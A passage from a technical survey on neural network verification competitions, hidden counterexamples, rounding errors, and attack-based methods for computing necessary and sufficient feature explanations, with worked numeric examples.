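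The 2026 competition allows a broader comparison. One of its entrants, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic program that runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with CROWN bounds, without any splitting. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in eight of the benchmarks (sets of related problems) on which SuperSimple also has results, so the number of problems with a counterexample is known:

| Benchmark | Problems with a counterexample | Found by SuperSimple's PGD |
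|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 47 | 38 |
| Logic puzzles encoded as networks | 50 | 34 |
| Five others | 68 | 68 |
| Total | 827 | 802 |

PGD found 97% of the counterexamples, but the sentence classifiers account for most of that figure. Without them, it found 140 of 165, or 85%. It missed none on six of the benchmarks and about a third of those in the logic puzzles, which are 3-SAT formulas built into networks much like those in the NP-hardness proofs. (The judges also scored 14 of SuperSimple's other answers on the puzzles as wrong.)

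For networks trained to be verifiable, proofs are harder to find than counterexamples. One benchmark contains 60 problems from the six networks in the earlier table, chosen to include many that are slow to solve. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also completed 27 proofs, while SuperSimple completed none. The other 22 problems remained unsolved, and PGD missed any counterexamples they may have.

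α,β-CROWN came first in the main track overall, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### Properties other than robustness

Many of these benchmarks test properties other than local robustness. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) shows how to use ordinary attacks on them by adding layers to the network so that a violation of the property becomes a wrong label.

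One competition benchmark uses a network that generates a picture of a car at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate y must stay between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Because y could be above U or below L, the method creates two problems, with margins U − y and y − L. Each margin is negative exactly when y violates the corresponding limit, and PGD can minimise it like any other margin.

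If a violation requires several conditions at once, the new margin is the largest of the individual margins, because all of them must be negative. ReLUs can compute this maximum. If the allowed inputs form a box with a different width for each input, an extra first layer can rescale it to the equal-sided box that most attacks are designed for. Agate, another 2026 entrant, combines all the ways of violating a property into one network instead of attacking them separately.

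The same approach covers monotonicity, which requires a larger input to give a larger output. The search is over pairs of inputs, x and a larger x′, and the margin is the output at x′ minus the output at x. The competition included 50 such problems on collision-avoidance networks, and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

A failed attack on the new network doesn't settle whether the original property holds. SobolBox, a third entrant, nevertheless treats a failed search as a proof. It samples and optimises over inputs, and returns "proved" if the outputs it has seen don't violate the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 correct proofs, although none of them was a proof, and scored only two of its answers as wrong.

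### Networks with hidden counterexamples

The judges often don't know the right answer to a problem. If two verifiers disagree, the judges run the network on the counterexample from the verifier that reported a violation. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed when no entrant finds a counterexample.

One vision transformer benchmark excludes almost every image on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. In 2023 the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every problem in the benchmark, but its proofs were later found to be unsound because of a fault in how it used an external solver. In 2026 another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. No verifier found a counterexample to any of the problems. ACT's answers may all be right, but the competition's method of checking can't confirm them.

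Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples that attacks don't find, so that a false proof reveals itself. For half of the inputs in each dataset, they chose a random perturbation within ε and a random wrong label. They then trained the network with two goals:

- It should give the wrong label at each chosen point, but only by a small margin. The loss for this goal stops falling once the wrong class leads by a set amount λ, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find.
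- It should resist PGD everywhere else. Training against only the newest PGD perturbations tended to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept those from several recent rounds and trained on all of them.

Afterwards they ran a stronger attack and discarded every input where it succeeded or where the chosen point had not become a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks of several designs. The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so a verifier can't score well by always returning "refuted". The benchmark exposed errors in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

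These counterexamples are meant to evade attacks, unlike the ones Zimmermann and colleagues planted to test attacks, which were meant to be findable. The networks show that ordinary training methods, without any cryptography, can hide counterexamples from strong gradient attacks. Hiding them took deliberate effort, so we can infer little from this result about how often hidden counterexamples arise by accident.

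A 2026 version of the benchmark has 60 problems, some with hidden counterexamples:

| Verifier | Counterexamples found | Proofs | Answers scored as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| N2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The benchmark has at least 45 counterexamples, and SuperSimple's PGD found none of them. The two verifiers in the table that found the most both use branch and bound, so a search that also uses bounds may find counterexamples that PGD misses. The team behind α,β-CROWN also designed the benchmark, which may have helped that verifier, but Vibecheck, from a different group, did nearly as well.

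A verifier can write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each step, which is a better safeguard than testing. Some verifiers already do this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Rounding errors in proofs

A correct proof may not apply to the program that runs the classifier, because most verifiers model the network with exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round after almost every operation. In single precision, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores and, if the margin is close to zero, different labels.

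Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit rounding error in verified networks. They searched systematically for inputs that a network misclassified when run in floating-point arithmetic, even though an exact verifier had declared the network robust there. They also built networks for which rounding error made a verifier based on looser bounds return a false proof.

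Rounding also complicates the judging of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so judges could count both answers as correct when one verifier proved a property and another "refuted" it with an input just outside the perturbation set. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the set, and the judges compute the outputs with one fixed version of the software. If the outputs violate the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier still gets its points, but the judges don't use the counterexample to mark another verifier's proof as wrong.

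A verifier can allow for rounding by widening each interval enough to include the possible error. PyRAT's developers say its calculations are sound in this sense on ordinary processors. Someone using a verifier without this feature can at least check how far the lower bound is above zero. A bound of 3.25, as in the toy network, leaves plenty of room for rounding errors, but a bound of 0.000001 may leave none.

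## Necessary and sufficient features

Once a counterexample has disproved local robustness at an input, the next question is which features must keep their original values to guarantee the label. In formal explanation, the answer is a set of features. Every definition below depends on whether a counterexample exists when some features are fixed and the rest can vary.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

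A set of features is sufficient if fixing them guarantees the label, whatever allowed values the other features take. The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing everything leaves only the original input, so the interesting sets are small. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features in which {2, 3} is minimal, because neither feature is sufficient alone, but it isn't minimum, because {1} is also sufficient.

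A set is contrastive if freeing its features, with all the others fixed, allows a counterexample. So a set is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not a sufficient set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, treat the minimal sets of each kind as answers to two questions. A minimal sufficient set answers "why this label?", and a minimal contrastive set answers "why not another?". (Papers in this field usually call them abductive and contrastive explanations.)

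Their definitions let a free feature take any value in its range. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) added the limit ε, which makes checking whether a set is sufficient a local robustness question on the restricted perturbation set from the first section. Attacks and verifiers therefore both apply.

A two-class classifier with three features shows how the definitions work. Its margin is

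m(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3.5

The original input is (1, 1, 1), where the margin is 1.5, and each free feature may take any value between 0 and 1. All the weights are positive, so the lowest margin occurs when every free feature is 0:

| Free features | Lowest margin | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | No |
| 1 | −1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 and 2 | −2.5 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | −2.5 | Yes |
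| 2 and 3 | −0.5 | Yes |
| All three | −3.5 | Yes |

The minimal contrastive sets are {1} and {2, 3}. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2}, which leaves only feature 3 free, and {1, 3}, which leaves only feature 2 free.

Features 2 and 3 can each be free on their own, but not together. More generally, Boumazouza and colleagues warn that a program that checks features one at a time and then frees all those that passed can end up with a set that guarantees nothing.

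### Necessary features

The proofs in this section rest on the fact that enlarging the free set never removes a counterexample. Suppose x′ is a counterexample when the features in F are free. Then x′ is an allowed input with a different label, and it agrees with the original on every feature outside F. If G contains F, every feature outside G is also outside F, so x′ agrees with the original there too and is still a counterexample when the features in G are free. Adding features to a contrastive set therefore leaves it contrastive, and the same holds for sufficient sets.

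A feature is absolutely necessary if freeing it alone allows a counterexample. Such a feature belongs to every sufficient set, because a set that omits it leaves it free and the counterexample still exists. Conversely, if freeing a feature alone allows no counterexample, the other features together form a sufficient set.

In the example, only feature 1 is absolutely necessary. Features 2 and 3 each belong to only one of the two minimal sufficient sets.

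In the second sense, a feature is necessary relative to a set A of features if freeing A alone allows no counterexample but freeing A and the feature together does. By the same argument, every sufficient set that leaves A free must then contain the feature, because omitting it would leave both A and the feature free, and the counterexample would still exist. In the example, feature 3 is necessary relative to {2}, and feature 2 is necessary relative to {3}. Absolute necessity is the case where A is empty.

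The two senses can differ enormously on images. The linear classifier from the section on FGSM has 784 weights of ±0.01 and a margin of 0.5. With ε = 0.15, each free pixel can lower the margin by 0.0015. Freeing 333 pixels can lower it by only 0.4995, which isn't enough to change the label, but freeing 334 can lower it by 0.501, which is. Any 334 pixels therefore form a minimal contrastive set, and any 451 pixels form a minimal sufficient set. There are more than 10²³⁰ such sufficient sets, and no pixel is absolutely necessary. But once any 333 pixels are free, each of the remaining 451 is necessary relative to them. A program that tries to free pixels from the top of the image downwards will therefore give the bottom of the image as its explanation, while one that works upwards will give the top. Both explanations are correct, but neither shows that one half of the image matters more than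 the other.

### The duality between the two kinds of set

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each set. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa.

A sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive set, because otherwise all of that contrastive set's features would be free to change and a counterexample would exist. Conversely, if a set S shares a feature with every contrastive set, then the features outside S can't form a contrastive set, so S is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with the two kinds of set exchanged shows that the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

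In the three-feature example, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and either 2 or 3, which gives {1, 2} and {1, 3} again. If no counterexample exists even with every feature free, there are no contrastive sets to hit, so the empty set is the only minimal sufficient set. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) identifies this as a special case of the duality.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, under this duality, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. Features that belong to neither kind of set never matter. All three features in the example belong to sets of both kinds, but only one meets the stronger condition of being absolutely necessary.

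Ignatiev and colleagues proved the duality for explanations of a single input in 2020, using a result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. Huang and Marques-Silva extended the duality to explanations with a limit ε. One of the paper's examples shows how the duality helps catch mistakes. A decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skips" for every long text and "reads" for every short text that starts a new thread. For a short follow-up, it predicts "reads" only if the author is known.

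For a short text by a known author in a new thread, Ignatiev and colleagues give length and thread as the only minimal sufficient set. But length and author are also sufficient, because the tree predicts "reads" for a short text by a known author in either kind of thread. The minimal contrastive sets are {length} and {thread, author}, and both sufficient sets are minimal hitting sets of these, as in the three-feature example with length as feature 1.

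In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved an earlier result that has a similar form but concerns sets of feature values without reference to any particular input. They defined an explanation as a minimal set of values that guarantees a label for every input that has them, and a counterexample as a minimal set of values that guarantees a different label. They proved that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature.

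They demonstrated this on small networks trained to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6 in black-and-white images. Only the pixels in a chosen patch could vary. For one image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels. Any one black pixel in it guaranteed the label "5", and only an entirely white patch gave "6". If the whole patch starts black, each pixel is therefore a sufficient set by itself, provided the rest of the image stays fixed. The only minimal contrastive set contains all 20 pixels, so no single pixel is necessary.

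The duality also has a practical use. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding contrastive sets first and then a smallest hitting set is often more efficient than searching for a minimum explanation directly, even though the hitting-set problem is NP-hard.

### How the answer depends on ε

In the three-feature example, suppose free features may now fall by at most ε. Freeing feature 1 then lowers the margin by 3ε, and freeing feature 2 or 3 lowers it by ε. The table leaves out the boundary values of ε, where the lowest margin is exactly zero:

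| ε | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets | Absolutely necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | None | The empty set | None |
| 0.3 to 0.375 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | None |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} | None |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | {1} | {1} | Feature 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | Feature 1 |

The box for a larger ε contains the box for any smaller ε, so a set that is contrastive at one ε stays contrastive at every larger ε, though it may stop being minimal. An absolutely necessary feature therefore stays necessary as ε grows. Increasing ε can make a sufficient set insufficient, but never the reverse. For example, {1} is sufficient at ε = 0.6 but not at ε = 0.8.

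The number of minimal sufficient sets can fall as ε grows, contrary to another of Huang and Marques-Silva's claims. It falls from three to two to one in the table, and from two to one in one of their own examples.

Which features are necessary or sufficient also depends on how distance is measured. In another of their examples, the classifier gives label 1 when x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and the original input is again (1, 1, 1). If free features can take any real value, changing any one of them far enough changes the label, so all three are absolutely necessary. If the absolute changes can add up to at most 1, only feature 1 is necessary, and fixing it is enough to keep the label.

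A feature's allowed range can have the same effect. If feature 1 in the linear example can't go below 0.6, freeing it lowers the margin by only 1.2, to 0.3. Then no feature is absolutely necessary, and any two of the three form a minimal sufficient set. A claim that a feature is necessary is therefore incomplete without the perturbation set.

### Counterexamples that could not occur

A box treats features as independent, although real features often aren't. Suppose x₁ in the three-feature example records whether a job applicant has a degree and x₂ whether they have a doctorate, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Freeing feature 1 alone gives the counterexample (0, 1, 1), an applicant with a doctorate and no degree. Someone could reasonably object that no such applicant exists, so this counterexample shouldn't affect what counts as an explanation.

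Suppose the perturbation set excludes inputs with x₁ below x₂. Freeing feature 1 alone then has no effect, because the fixed doctorate forces x₁ to stay at 1. The minimal contrastive sets become {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and the minimal sufficient sets become {2} and {1, 3}, so feature 1 is no longer necessary.

The earlier proofs still hold with such a constraint, since they work for any fixed set of allowed inputs. Excluding inputs can only remove counterexamples, so a sufficient set remains sufficient and a feature that wasn't absolutely necessary doesn't become so. However, a feature that was necessary may no longer be. If nobody knows which inputs are realistic, a proof of sufficiency over the whole box therefore still holds, but a claim of necessity depends on whether its counterexample could occur.

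*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) distinguishes three ways to decide which inputs count: all of them, those that meet stated constraints, or those drawn from a probability distribution. Tools based on automated reasoning assume the first. The third can break the proofs if the guarantee allows some changed labels. Suppose the original input is (1, 1), the label changes only at (0, 1), and each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Freeing the first feature changes the label half of the time, but freeing both changes it only a quarter of the time. If a guarantee allows changes in up to 30% of cases, it holds when no features are fixed but fails when only the second is fixed. Fixing an additional feature can't make the guarantee fail when a single counterexample is enough to break it.

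Wachter and colleagues, who proposed explaining automated decisions by the smallest change that would have altered them, objected that adversarially perturbed images don't represent "possible worlds". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, find this unsatisfying because people see manipulated images all the time, and some perturbed images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. This is a good reply for security purposes, since an attacker can submit any image, but it is weaker when the purpose is to explain how the classifier treats ordinary photographs, because an image that no camera would produce may reveal little about that.

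### Gradients, changed pixels and causes

A feature can be necessary even if its gradient is small. The one-feature version of the flat-margin classifier from an earlier section has a zero gradient at the original input, but its feature is still necessary because moving it above 0.7 changes the label.

A large gradient doesn't make a feature necessary either. Suppose the three-feature classifier has a fourth feature with weight −10, and a constant that keeps the original margin at 1.5:

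m(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 10x₄ + 6.5

The original value of x₄ is 1, the top of its range, so x₄ can only decrease, and decreasing it raises the margin. Feature 4 therefore belongs to no minimal sufficient set and no minimal contrastive set, even though it has by far the largest gradient.

Not every pixel that an attack changes is necessary. Huang and Marques-Silva show that the features in which a counterexample differs from the original form a contrastive set. Every sufficient set therefore contains at least one of them, but not necessarily all. On the three-feature classifier with ε = 1, FGSM moves every feature and ends at (0, 0, 0), which shows that at least one feature has to be fixed but not which. The problem is much worse on photographs, where FGSM usually changes nearly every pixel.

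Non-robust features differ from necessary features. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019), attribute adversarial examples to features of the data. Freiesleben, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), describes these features as highly predictive but non-robust. A non-robust feature is a pattern that a classifier can compute from the input, such as a faint texture, and that small perturbations can make useless or misleading. Whether the pattern is predictive depends on the whole dataset, whereas a necessary feature, in the sense used here, is one input value that is necessary for one label at one input. A texture spread across thousands of pixels may determine the label even though none of those pixels is necessary.

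Showing that a feature is necessary for a classifier's decision also doesn't show that it causes anything outside the classifier. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who is rejected by the bank's program but gets the loan after claiming to have two more pets than she does. If nothing else on the form has changed, the number of pets is a necessary feature of the rejection. The program's decision depends on that entry, but that doesn't mean pets help anyone repay a loan. The definition also holds every other entry fixed. In real life, a higher salary may lead to more savings and fewer debts, so changing one feature in the world can have a different effect from changing one number on the form.

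Even a correct claim of necessity may explain very little. Browne and Swift cite work by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel was enough to fool a network on most images. Each such pixel is absolutely necessary if it may take any colour, but someone who learns that a particular pixel has to stay grey still doesn't know what the network recognised. Browne and Swift argue that this differs from explaining a loan decision by income because people know what an income is and why it might matter for a loan, while a single pixel has almost no meaning by itself.

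### Scoring features by attack

Some researchers score features using attacks alone, without proof. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid a bias in earlier scores. Those scores "remove" a feature by setting it to a reference value. If that value is black, removing a dark pixel changes almost nothing, so the scores can overlook a dark-coloured dog.

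An explanation can be evaluated by measuring the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label when only certain features may vary. A good explanation should get a low value when only its own features may vary, and a high value when only the remaining features may vary. Under the maximum norm, the explanation {1} in the three-feature example gets 0.5 when only feature 1 may vary and 0.75 when only the other two may vary.

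A greedy search builds an explanation by starting with no features and repeatedly adding the one that most improves the chosen value. This can go wrong when features matter only in combination. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) describes a version called Greedy-AS that takes interactions into account. At each step it samples 1,000 subsets of the features not yet chosen, uses a regression to estimate how much each feature contributes, and adds 10% of the features.

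Hsieh and colleagues call the resulting explanations "loosely necessary and sufficient". They estimate the smallest perturbation with PGD because they consider verifiers too slow and often too imprecise. If PGD finds a counterexample by perturbing only the explanation's own features, the set is certainly contrastive at that distance. Failing to find a small perturbation of the remaining features doesn't prove sufficiency, because one may still exist.

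The necessary half is also weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the chosen features are contrastive as a group. In the three-feature example, {2, 3} is contrastive although neither feature is absolutely necessary. The method does have an advantage over scores that highlight only bright pixels. In an image of a 2, it also highlighted black areas where white strokes would turn the digit into a 0, 8 or 9.

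Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, build explanations from the changes an attack makes to an image. Their method, AXAI, runs PGD under the Euclidean norm and keeps only the pixels that changed most. It then divides the image into segments of similar colour and presents those with the highest share of strongly changed pixels as the explanation. The Euclidean norm lets the size of the change vary between pixels, whereas the equal-sized changes of FGSM would leave little to rank. AXAI was also several times faster than two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, on an ordinary processor.

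As evidence, Rahnama and Tseng attacked ImageNet images again while letting only some of the pixels vary. When they perturbed the 15% of pixels with the largest increases and the 15% with the largest decreases, a ResNet-34 network's accuracy was 7%. When they perturbed only the other 70%, accuracy was 88%. The successful attacks prove that the strongly changed pixels are contrastive as a group for most images. Fixing those pixels also seems to protect the label often, but the evidence for this again comes from failed attacks.

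On most images, attacking only the pixels that PGD changed most was not sufficient to change the label. Perturbing only the top 1% at each end left accuracy at 80%, whereas holding those pixels fixed and perturbing all the others reduced it to 12%. These tests also concern individual pixels, whereas AXAI shows users whole segments, which can include many pixels that the attack barely changed.

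## Using attacks to find necessary features

To find necessary features, a program must repeatedly check whether a counterexample exists when some features are free and the others are fixed. It can use an attack to find a counterexample or a verifier to prove that there isn't one.

### The deletion algorithm

Huang and Marques-Silva compute a minimal sufficient set as follows:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
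2. Free the next feature, along with any features that earlier tests left free.
3. If no counterexample exists, leave the feature free. If one exists, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 for every feature, then return the fixed ones.

Take the three-feature classifier from the previous section, with margin 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3.5. The original input is (1, 1, 1), and free features may take any value between 0 and 1. The order of the tests decides which explanation comes out:

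| Order | Feature tested | Free during the test | Lowest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | Leave 3 free |
| | 2 | 2 and 3 | −0.5 | Fix 2 |
| | 1 | 1 and 3 | −2.5 | Fix 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Leave 2 free |
| | 3 | 2 and 3 | −0.5 | Fix 3 |
| | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2.5 | Fix 1 |

The first order gives {1, 2} and the second gives {1, 3}. Both sets are minimal, because freeing any fixed feature at the end would allow a counterexample. Freeing it already allowed one when the algorithm fixed it, the features that were free then are still free, and freeing more features never removes a counterexample.

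Each fixed feature is necessary relative to the features that were already free when the algorithm tested it. In the first order, features 1 and 2 are both necessary relative to {3}. Feature 1 is also absolutely necessary, but the trace doesn't show this, and finding it out takes a separate test with only feature 1 free.

The algorithm needs one test per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image, and each test checks local robustness, which may take exponential time. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier tools could compute minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs.

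### Replacing the verifier with an attack

PGD is much faster than a verifier, so it is tempting to run the deletion algorithm with PGD alone and leave a feature free whenever the attack fails. Suppose PGD starts at the original input and takes 10 steps of 0.05, so that no feature can fall below 0.5. In the order 3, 2, 1, the program does the following:

- It frees feature 3. PGD reaches a margin of 1 and fails, correctly.
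- It frees features 2 and 3. PGD reaches a margin of 0.5 and fails, although (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample.
- It frees all three features. PGD finds a counterexample on the seventh step, so the program fixes feature 1.

The program returns {1}, which is not a sufficient set, because (1, 0, 0) leaves feature 1 unchanged and has a margin of −0.5. The one successful attack shows that {1, 2, 3} is contrastive, but not that feature 1 is necessary relative to {2, 3}, because freeing features 2 and 3 was already enough to change the label.

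The safe rule is to keep a feature fixed after a failed attack unless a verifier proves that it can be free. The resulting set of features is always sufficient, but it may include redundant ones. For example, if the verifier runs out of time on features 3 and 2, the program returns all three features, although two would be sufficient. With PGD and no verifier, the program never frees a feature, so it always returns the whole input.

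An attack is more useful by itself when the goal is a contrastive set. Izza and Marques-Silva give a reversed version of the deletion algorithm that starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, as long as a counterexample remains. On the three-feature classifier in the order 1, 2, 3, it keeps feature 1 fixed because (1, 0, 0) is still a counterexample, but it has to free features 2 and 3 again, so it returns {2, 3}.

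If the program searches with PGD, it may miss a counterexample and return a larger set than necessary, but the set is always contrastive because the program has a counterexample for it. If only one feature remains, that counterexample shows, without a verifier, that the feature is absolutely necessary.

Izza and Marques-Silva also combine the two algorithms to list every minimal set of both kinds. A logic solver proposes a set of features to free. If freeing them allows a counterexample, the program shrinks the set to a minimal contrastive set and bars later proposals from freeing all of its features together. Otherwise, it shrinks the set of fixed features to a minimal sufficient set and requires every later proposal to free at least one of its features. On the three-feature classifier, four rounds find {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1} and {2, 3}, after which no proposal meets all the conditions. On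 images the list can be too long to finish, as with the linear classifier that has more than 10²³⁰ minimal sufficient sets.

### Batches and the order of tests

VeriX (2023) and VeriX+ (2024), by Min Wu and colleagues, apply the deletion approach to image classifiers with an exact verifier. VeriX tests one feature at a time, while VeriX+ tests a batch and, if it can't prove the batch can be free, splits it in half and tests each half. Boumazouza and colleagues note that this gives the same explanation as testing features one at a time, but with fewer calls to the verifier. VeriX+ also has a slower search method that can produce smaller explanations.

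Batches save time only if many consecutive features in the order can be free. De Palma and colleagues ran both strategies with the same verifier. On a network with two layers of ten ReLUs, binary search reduced the average time per MNIST image from 183 to 65 seconds. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, whose explanations contained more than half of the pixels, it increased the time from 7,980 to 9,165 seconds, because most batches failed and had to be split.

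The order matters even more for the size of the explanation. On another small network, trained on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, explanations averaged 737 features with the VeriX order, 357 with the VeriX+ order, and 352 with an order by De Palma and colleagues. They compute a lower bound on the margin with each feature free by itself, then start with the features whose bound is highest. VeriX+ instead uses a bound on the original class's score, which ignores how much the other scores can rise.

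Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good feature order is circular. A good order puts the unimportant features first, but the explanation is supposed to identify those features.

### Fixing features in parallel

FAME (Boumazouza et al., ICLR 2026) avoids choosing an order in advance. It uses bounds to free features in batches and attacks to fix them in batches, and the two steps need different kinds of test.

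Individual tests can't justify freeing several features together, as features 2 and 3 of the three-feature classifier showed, so FAME tests a batch A jointly. A verifier computes a linear upper bound on each rival class's lead over the original class, which gives

Φ(A) = max over rivals i of [ bᵢ + Σ over j in A of cᵢⱼ ]

where bᵢ is the bound at the original input and cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can add to it. If Φ(A) is negative, freeing all of A is safe. For the three-feature classifier the bound is exact, with b = −1.5 and contributions of 3, 1 and 1. Freeing feature 2 gives −0.5, which is safe, but adding feature 3 gives 0.5, which isn't.

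Finding the largest safe batch is a knapsack problem in which each feature uses part of a limited budget for every rival class. In a single round, FAME's greedy rule was 9 to 13 times faster than an exact solver and gave explanations only 6 to 9 features larger. FAME then computes tighter bounds by allowing only a few more features to change, and tries to free another batch.

Individual tests are enough for fixing features. Once the verifier has proved that A can be free, any other feature is necessary relative to A if an attack finds a counterexample with A and that feature free. The program can fix all such features together. With A = {2} in the three-feature classifier, FGSM finds a counterexample when feature 1 is also freed, and again when feature 3 is freed instead. Fixing both gives the minimal set {1, 3} without another proof.

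Attacks save the most work when A is as large as possible. In the linear classifier with 784 pixels and ε = 0.15, any 333 pixels can be free, but no more. Once a verifier has proved this for one set of 333, checking each of the other 451 pixels takes one FGSM attack, and all the attacks can run in parallel.

The FAME paper's pseudocode for this step is ambiguous. For each feature i, it gives the attack a set containing every candidate except i, without making clear whether those features are fixed or free. The sound test frees A and feature i and fixes everything else, which also fits the paper's written description of relaxing one specific feature.

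If the attack freed every feature except i, a counterexample would show only that fixing i is not enough to guarantee the label, not that i is necessary. The four-feature classifier from the previous section, with margin 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 10x₄ + 6.5, is an example. With features 1, 2 and 3 free, (0, 0, 0, 1) is a counterexample, so the program would wrongly report feature 4 as necessary, although no minimal sufficient set contains it.

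After the attacks, FAME passes the undecided features to VeriX+ and its exact verifier, Marabou. Boumazouza and colleagues compared this with VeriX+ alone on fully connected (FC) and convolutional (CNN) networks. The sizes and times are averages per image, and the last column gives the number of candidates left for VeriX+:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME before the exact step | FAME with VeriX+ | Candidates |
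|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.16 features, 13.87 s | 225.14 features, 8.78 s | 224.41 features, 13.72 s | 44.21 |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.78 features, 56.72 s | 122.09 features, 5.60 s | 113.53 features, 33.75 s | 104.09 |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.42 features, 56.18 s | 332.74 features, 5.26 s | 332.66 features, 9.26 s | 11.93 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.28 features, 185.03 s | 322.42 features, 7.42 s | 322.42 features, 138.12 s | 219.57 |

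The paper reports that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations and is significantly faster, but two rows of the results don't fit this. On MNIST-FC the times are practically equal. On GTSRB-FC the accelerated explanation is about six times faster to compute but 6% larger. Both results can be correct, because a minimal set needn't be the smallest one. It is harder to understand why the GTSRB-FC explanation grew from 243.18 features after a single round of freeing to 332.74 after further rounds, which should only free more features.

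These results don't show how much the attack step contributes, because the comparison has no version of FAME without it. The number of candidates gives some indirect evidence, if it counts the features the attacks left undecided. In that case, the attacks settled 96% of the remaining features on GTSRB-FC and 80% on MNIST-FC, but only 32% on GTSRB-CNN and 15% on MNIST-CNN. The exact step then took 4 to 5 seconds on the FC networks, 28 seconds on MNIST-CNN and 131 seconds on GTSRB-CNN. It took longer when there were more candidates, although the networks also differ in other ways.

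VeriX+ used FGSM as its attack, with PGD as an option. On GTSRB-CNN, it freed none of the roughly 220 candidates. Either FGSM had missed a counterexample for each, or Marabou couldn't decide some of them. A stronger attack might therefore have saved much of the 131 seconds.

FAME can also give explanations for networks that are too large for the exact step. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on a CIFAR-10 network with residual connections. On the same network, one round of FAME's bounds freed only about 6 of 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes per image. Without the exact step, these explanations are sufficient but may not be minimal.

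### Reusing earlier attacks

Consecutive tests in the deletion algorithm are almost the same, since each usually frees just one more feature. FaVeX (De Palma et al., ECOOP 2026) uses this similarity to speed up both proofs and attacks.

Each search returns z, the point it found closest to a wrong label. When the next test frees another feature, FaVeX first runs ordinary PGD on all the free features. If this fails, it holds the earlier features at their values in z and varies only the new one. It starts 128 searches in parallel, including one at each end of the new feature's range, and runs 10 PGD steps in each.

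When the features are taken in the order 3, 2, 1, the first search on the three-feature classifier ends at (1, 1, 0), where the margin is 0.5. The next search keeps x₃ at 0, varies only x₂, and goes directly to the counterexample (1, 0, 0).

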